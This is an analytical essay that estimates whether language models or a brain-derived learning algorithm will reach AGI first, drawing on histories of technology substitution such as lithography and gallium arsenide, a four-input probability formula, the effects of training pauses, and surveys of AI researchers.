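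The challengers to optical lithography had to meet a standard that kept rising. Developers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than $1 billion on the technology. Experts at the time expected optical lithography to stay at the leading edge for only three or four more years, and they were wrong again. Chipmakers did not begin mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a far shorter wavelength and needs mirrors instead of lenses, until around 2019.

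Silicon also remained the standard material for processors, even though electrons move about six times more easily in gallium arsenide. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, bet his company on gallium arsenide in the late 1980s. The company delivered only one of its Cray-3 supercomputers, in 1993, which ran at about 474 million cycles a second. It went bankrupt in 1995, and by 2000 ordinary silicon processors were running at more than a billion cycles a second. Gallium arsenide was brittle and expensive, and it lacked the natural insulating oxide that makes silicon transistors easy to mass-produce. It was profitable in lasers and later in mobile-phone radios, but that success never made it competitive in processors.

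### How long it takes a better technology to win

Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, followed all ten new generations of lithography machines that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. At launch, each generation could print finer features than the leading one, but some took over quickly and others never did. Adner and Kapoor attribute the differences to whether the new machines could use existing masks and resists, and to how much the old generation could still improve.

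| Masks and resists | Old generation's room to improve | Newcomers | Years from first sale to overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable | Little | 4 | 3 on average |
| Reusable | Much | 1 | 7 |
| New ones needed | Much | 3 | More than 11 on average; one never did |
| New ones needed | Little | 2 | Never |

The pattern is of limited use for forecasting because Adner and Kapoor judged an old generation's room to improve by how much it later improved. The need for new masks and resists was easier to see in advance. A brain-derived algorithm would probably need new training environments, new software and years of tuning, so the slower transitions are the better guide. They also give some support to the earlier estimate of one to ten years from a working algorithm to AGI, particularly the upper half of that range.

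In lithography, the success rate of newcomers depends on what counts as a new technology. Seven of the ten new generations replaced the one before, so newcomers won 70% of the time if each generation counts. But all seven winners used light, and the two generations that didn't both failed, so newcomers never won if optical lithography counts as a single technology. It is similarly unclear whether a hybrid of the transformer counts as a new technology. A brain-derived algorithm that replaced pretraining would be more like a switch to X-rays than like a new lens.

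### What separated the winners

| Challenger | How near the incumbent was to its limit | Early niche | What it could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | Very near, at high speed | Fighter aircraft | Airframes and turbine skills |
| Transistors | Fairly near, because of heat and failures | Hearing aids and radios | Circuit knowledge and software |
| Deep networks | Unknown, but progress was slow | Reading cheques | Labelled photographs and gaming chips |
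| Neural translation | Unknown | Ranking the old system's output | Translated texts and data centres |
| X-rays and electron beams | Far | Small-scale production | Few masks or resists |
| Gallium arsenide | Far | Lasers and phone radios | Little of silicon's manufacturing |

These six cases can't show how often challengers win, because they are famous and choosing four wins and two failures fixed the success rate. They are better evidence about why challengers win. All six had a niche to start in and two still failed, so a niche isn't enough. The winners could reuse more than the failures could, and they faced incumbents that were near a limit or improving slowly.

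Like silicon, language models are still improving quickly. They also resemble piston engines if Byrnes is right that imitation has a ceiling. Engineers correctly predicted the propeller's limit from a physical principle, but others who used one to predict the limit of lithography were wrong because they assumed that the lenses and customers of the time would not change.

The part of Byrnes's argument that relies on fixed weights resembles the mistaken forecast, because developers can choose not to fix the weights. His deeper claim, that no system built around a language model will invent and build on its own concepts for years, would, if true, describe a limit like the propeller's. The cases show that a forecaster should list the assumptions behind a supposed limit and check which of them somebody is already working to remove.

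### Lock-in through increasing returns

An incumbent can also survive because so many people already use it. The economist Brian Arthur gave the standard explanation in 1989. Suppose a technology becomes more valuable with each user, because users attract suppliers, skills and compatible products. If each user adds an amount r, a customer who prefers technology B by an amount g will still choose technology A when

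r × (n_A − n_B) > g

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of users. Say g is 5 and r is 0.1. Once A is more than 50 users ahead, even people who like B better choose A, and its lead can only grow. If customers with opposite tastes arrive in random order, one technology gets that far ahead after about 2,600 customers on average, but chance decides which. The winner need not be the one that would have been better with equal numbers of users.

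The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David used in 1985 to show how an inferior standard could persist. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard's superiority was weak, and that Dvorak himself had been involved in producing some of it. Increasing returns are real, but it is hard to find clear cases in which they permanently kept out a much better technology. Transistors still replaced vacuum tubes, and Google abandoned phrase-based translation within about two years of the first competitive neural results.

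Language models benefit from increasing returns through their revenue, specialised software, trained engineers and chips designed around them. This supports premise 3 of the head-start argument, because a challenger will find it hard to attract money, but it doesn't support premise 2. If language models can't reach AGI by increments, lock-in would keep companies working on the wrong approach for longer and delay AGI by every route.

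### Where the comparison breaks down

Most studies of technological substitution examine which technology eventually leads, whereas the head-start argument is about which one reaches a fixed threshold first. If a brain-derived system overtook language models after they had reached AGI, that would not refute the argument.

The history of aircraft speed shows that whether a head start is enough depends on where the threshold is. The first aircraft to pass 400 miles an hour, in 1931, was a piston-engined seaplane. But no propeller aircraft could fly faster than sound in level flight, and the first aircraft to do so, in 1947, was a rocket plane rather than a jet. If AGI under the educated-adult definition is like 400 miles an hour, language models' head start may well be enough. If the threshold is running a company unaided, and that is as unreachable for language models as the speed of sound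 was for propeller aircraft, their head start would not help, and a third approach might still get there before a brain-derived algorithm.

A later technology can also reach a threshold first when the earlier one would eventually have got there, if the earlier one is improving slowly and still has far to go. On ImageNet, a person who had practised the task had an error rate of about 5%. Hand-designed features would have reached that rate around 2020 if they had kept improving at their 2010 to 2011 pace, but deep networks reached it in 2015.

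Language models also differ from earlier incumbents because they may help build their rival. A piston engine couldn't help anyone design a jet engine. Chips made by lithography did go into the computers that engineers used to design the next machines, but people still came up with the ideas. According to Transformer, some people are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, the 11 years that some lithography machines took to displace their predecessors would be a poor guide to how long a brain-derived algorithm would take. Automated researchers could find settings and write software faster, though each large training run would still take weeks or months. They would also speed up work on language models, and no earlier technology shows which of the two would gain more.

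## Combining the estimates into a probability

A short formula combines the separate estimates into the probability that language models reach AGI before a brain-derived algorithm does. The inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. The formula is most useful for finding which disagreements about the inputs substantially change the result.

### A formula with four inputs

Let q be the chance that language models never reach AGI, whatever new ideas they absorb. If they can reach it, a is their median wait in years. A brain-derived algorithm can't reach AGI until at least D years have passed, and b is its median wait after that. If each approach has the same chance of success in every year in which it could succeed, then

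P(incumbent first) = (1 − q) × [1 − 2^(−D/a) × a/(a + b)]

Suppose q = 30%, a = 6, b = 15 and D = 5. If language models can reach AGI, the chance that they still haven't done so after five years is 2^(−5/6), or 56%. From then on either approach can succeed. A median of six years means a chance of about 11% a year and a median of 15 means about 4.5%, so if neither has succeeded by then, the brain-derived algorithm has a 6/21, or 29%, chance of getting there first. Its overall chance of coming first is therefore 16% (0.56 × 0.29), and language models have the other 84%. Multiplying that 84% by the 70% chance that language models can reach AGI at all gives a 59% chance that they get there first.

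The 30% for q reflects uncertainty about whether the remaining gaps need a different kind of learning. Setting a to six years puts the median date in late 2032, between Khoja's even odds by the end of 2028 and Karpathy's ten years from 2025. D is the time needed to validate and scale the algorithm, and b covers the search for it. The order of these two stages doesn't affect the result. A 15-year median for the search means a 37% chance of discovery within ten years. This is close to the top of the earlier range of 10% to 40%, so the base case uses an optimistic estimate for the brain-derived algorithm.

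| Change to the base case | Chance that language models come first |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| q = 10% | 76% |
| q = 60% | 34% |
| a = 3 | 66% |
| a = 12 | 47% |
| b = 8 | 53% |
| b = 66 (a 10% chance of discovery within ten years) | 67% |
| D = 1 | 52% |
| D = 10 | 64% |

### Why q matters most

Changing q by ten points changes the answer by more than eight. The other inputs affect only the part of the formula in square brackets, which is already 84% and can't exceed 100%, so language models would come first only 70% of the time even if the brain-derived algorithm never arrived. Speeding up that algorithm by cutting b from 15 years to 8 lowers language models' chance of coming first by just six points. This is because, if language models can reach general intelligence at all, they have a 44% chance of doing so before the brain-derived algorithm can enter the race.

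Steven Byrnes would put q close to 100%. If q is 95%, language models have a 4% chance of getting there first against the base-case challenger, and their chance can't exceed 5% however long the brain's algorithm takes to find. If q is 5%, their chance against the same challenger is 80%. Nobody has yet shown a language model building on its own concepts for months, or shown that language models can't be made to, so any q from 20% to 50% seems defensible. Their chance is then 67% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end.

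The inputs also depend on the standard for AGI. Under the educated-adult standard, someone might put q at 15% and a at 4 years, which gives a probability of 77%. If the standard is running a company unaided, the same person might choose 50% and 12 years, which gives 33%.

The answer also depends on the rule on absorption. The definition of q above counts an absorbed idea as a success for language models. Under a stricter rule, where the head-start argument holds only if incremental gains are enough, we have to include the chance that a big idea is missing. Demis Hassabis puts that chance at about 50%, which on its own would lower the answer to 42%.

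### What the other 41% contains

Language models have a 59% chance of reaching AGI first, and the other 41% is split between the brain-derived algorithm and other outcomes. In 11 of those 41 percentage points, language models could have reached AGI but the brain-derived algorithm got there sooner. In the other 30, language models never reach it. A brain-derived algorithm might then win after a long wait, but so might Yann LeCun's world models, David Silver's trial-and-error learners or a method nobody has thought of yet. AGI might also never be built. If half of the 30 points went to the brain-derived algorithm, its chance of coming first would be about 26%.

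The formula also assumes that the challenger eventually succeeds. If there is a 30% chance that it never does, language models' chance rises from 59% to 62%. But language models may have more than one rival. Adding a second new paradigm with the same five-year delay and 15-year median halves the rivals' combined median to 7.5 years and lowers language models' chance of beating both to 53%.

### When one input changes another

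The calculation wrongly treats the inputs as independent. If language models improve faster than expected, cutting a from 6 years to 3, and nothing else changes, their chance of coming first rises from 59% to 66%. But better language models might also help somebody find and scale the brain's algorithm. If they speed up that work by the same factor, cutting b to 7.5 years and D to 2.5, the chance returns to 59%, because it depends only on the ratios between the three times. If they help more than that, cutting b to 5 and D to 1, the chance falls to 49%, so progress in language models can also weaken the head-start argument.

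In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects research to speed up further once AI systems contribute to it. Byrnes expects them to help no more than earlier research tools did. But in *Foom & Doom 1*, he compared the search for a brain-derived algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, and AI systems helped produce November's machine-verified proof of that hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). If they can help with the problem he chose as his example, they may also help with the cortex.

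The comparison is limited because a computer can check a proof, while a theory of the cortex has to fit real brains or work when somebody builds it. VentureBeat reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, but nobody knows which strategy to supply for the cortex.

Neuroscience can also help language models. Fast progress by neuroscientists might cut b to 8, which by itself lowers language models' chance to 53%. If developers use some of the same findings and a falls from 6 to 4, the chance is 60%, slightly higher than before either estimate changed.

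Time changes q too. If language models go t years without reaching AGI, the chance that they never will rises to

q′ = q / (q + (1 − q) × 2^(−t/a))

q rises from 30% to 46% after six years and 63% after twelve. Language models' chance of coming first drops from 59% to 38% if neither approach has produced AGI by late 2032, and to 26% if neither has by late 2038.

### Pauses and slowdowns

If governments stopped work on frontier language models for two years and left other approaches alone, language models' chance of reaching AGI first would fall from 59% to 56%. This pause would have the same effect as cutting the challenger's minimum delay from five years to three. A five-year pause would lower the chance to 50%, and a ten-year pause to 40%. A pause that completely stopped both approaches would delay AGI without changing either one's chance of reaching it first.

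The indirect effects could be larger. If a two-year pause sent enough money and talent to the rival approach to cut b to 8, language models' chance would fall to 49%. A lasting slowdown that doubled a to 12 years would lower their chance more than a five-year halt would, because progress resumes at full speed after a halt.

Byrnes's argument suggests that a pause would slow language models more than a brain-derived algorithm. Public campaigns against AGI concentrate on language models, but he worries most about researchers who test new paradigms on toy models and publish the results. These researchers can tell campaigners that they don't like language models either. Although he would like AGI to come later, he thinks regulation of such work is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. Once the new paradigm is developed, he expects tens of thousands of organisations or people to be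 able to train a superintelligence, far too many to control with a rule aimed at a few giant data centres. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that early versions will need large clusters, the rule would also cover the brain-derived algorithm, at least when somebody tried to scale it.

Developers paused some training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt to part of the company's reinforcement learning in August, and the Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The company still had GPT-6.2 Astra in use by late November. Even if every developer had stopped for two months, the probability given by the formula would change by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

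The calls for slowing down went further than the pauses. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a slower pace on 12 September and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. He said that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop unilaterally. But coordination matters a great deal to the head-start argument, because the head start belongs to language models as an approach, not to one company. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would preserve most of language models' lead.

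A mandatory pause in the United States looks unlikely for now. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation and prefers a voluntary system in which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

Researchers are divided over the pace of AI development. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked what pace of global development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Of those surveyed, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys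 had different respondents and questions, so the size of any shift is unclear.

### What surveys have asked

These inputs come from one person's judgement because few surveys ask experts which approach will reach general intelligence. Two surveys ask whether today's methods are enough. One is in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Cybernews ran the other, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises. Two larger projects ask only for dates: the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

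| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Answer | About methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely | Yes |
| Cybernews | 103 published AI researchers, October 2026 | Does AGI need a fundamental breakthrough? | 52% yes; 26% said current methods might be enough, 19% that they are | Yes |
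| Forecasting Research Institute | A standing panel of experts, April and May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so when? | 80% chance; if so, 2050 | No |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 published AI researchers, December 2024 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2042 | No |

Critics of language models often cite the 76% figure. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as a finding about large language models, although the survey question covered every current approach. Academics made up 67% of the sample, according to The Decoder, and people in companies made up 19%, according to van der Weij. Academics have a smaller financial stake in the answer than company staff do, but they see less of what the companies are building.

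The 76% is also a poor estimate of q, because the question was about scaling alone. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report and works at IBM, suggested in an interview with Brodsky (*Beyond big models*) that a language model could propose an answer and a symbolic program could check whether it makes logical sense. If that produced AGI, language models would have reached it by incorporating the checker. Some of Rossi's evidence is also out of date. She pointed out that models able to solve olympiad problems still failed at primary-school arithmetic, but GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks scale by August 2025.

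Suppose somebody treats 76%, which is a share of respondents, as the probability that scaling alone fails. If developers had a 50% chance of fixing the problem by adding something, q would be 38%, and language models would come first 52% of the time. If they had an 85% chance, q would be 11%, and language models would come first 74% of the time. The survey gives no basis for choosing between the two chances of a fix.

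Cybernews asked about breakthroughs more directly, but surveyed only 103 people. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the 52% would be about ten points. About 66% of the same people said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must believe both this and that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. This somewhat supports Alexander's claim that needing a new idea doesn't imply a long wait.

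A breakthrough wouldn't necessarily replace language models, either. Hassabis thinks one or two breakthroughs may be missing but still expects pretraining to be part of the final design.

### What the dates can and can't add

A forecast of when AGI of any kind will arrive is almost no evidence about which approach will reach it first. If a, b and D all quadruple, AGI arrives decades later, but language models' chance of being first is still 59%. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 as a, without changing the rival's times, would cut that chance to 33%. But it would also mean a median of 20 years for the brain-derived algorithm, which contradicts the panel's view that AGI by any route will probably take longer than that.

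The panel's median year for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Combining it with the 80% chance of that gives a later date, roughly 2057, as the year when AGI becomes more likely than not. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question is also worded as a prediction of what most panelists will say. A forum post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticises this type of wording, but a commenter replies that people may answer more truthfully about others than about themselves. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers might bear on q, but the institute's summary doesn't report them.

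The AI Impacts survey's results also depend on wording. When it asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2042 to 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so these answers are hard to reconcile. Portfolio reports that only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and that staff of frontier laboratories were probably under-represented because their companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns of a bias in the other direction, because people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to enter the field. The 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked people to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so its dates don't account for any pause.

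Recent events suggest that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are too cautious about the near future. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the November proof stands, this has happened 14 years before that date. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would grow from Mythos's figure to eight hours in less than six months.

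Language models improve fastest in mathematics and software, so caution about them doesn't prove that 2050 is the wrong date for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved their dates earlier in recent years and none was especially reliable.

Unlike the large surveys, Alexander's forecast comes with reasons that bear on q. In *My AI Opinions* he gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. His reasons for the later dates include the possibilities that existing AI may be fundamentally unsuitable in a way that its other limitations currently hide, and that makeshift notes may not compensate for its lack of continual learning. Someone with his forecast could therefore expect AGI fairly soon and still have a high q, if most of the probability after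 2034 comes from scenarios in which language models fail and another approach has to replace them.
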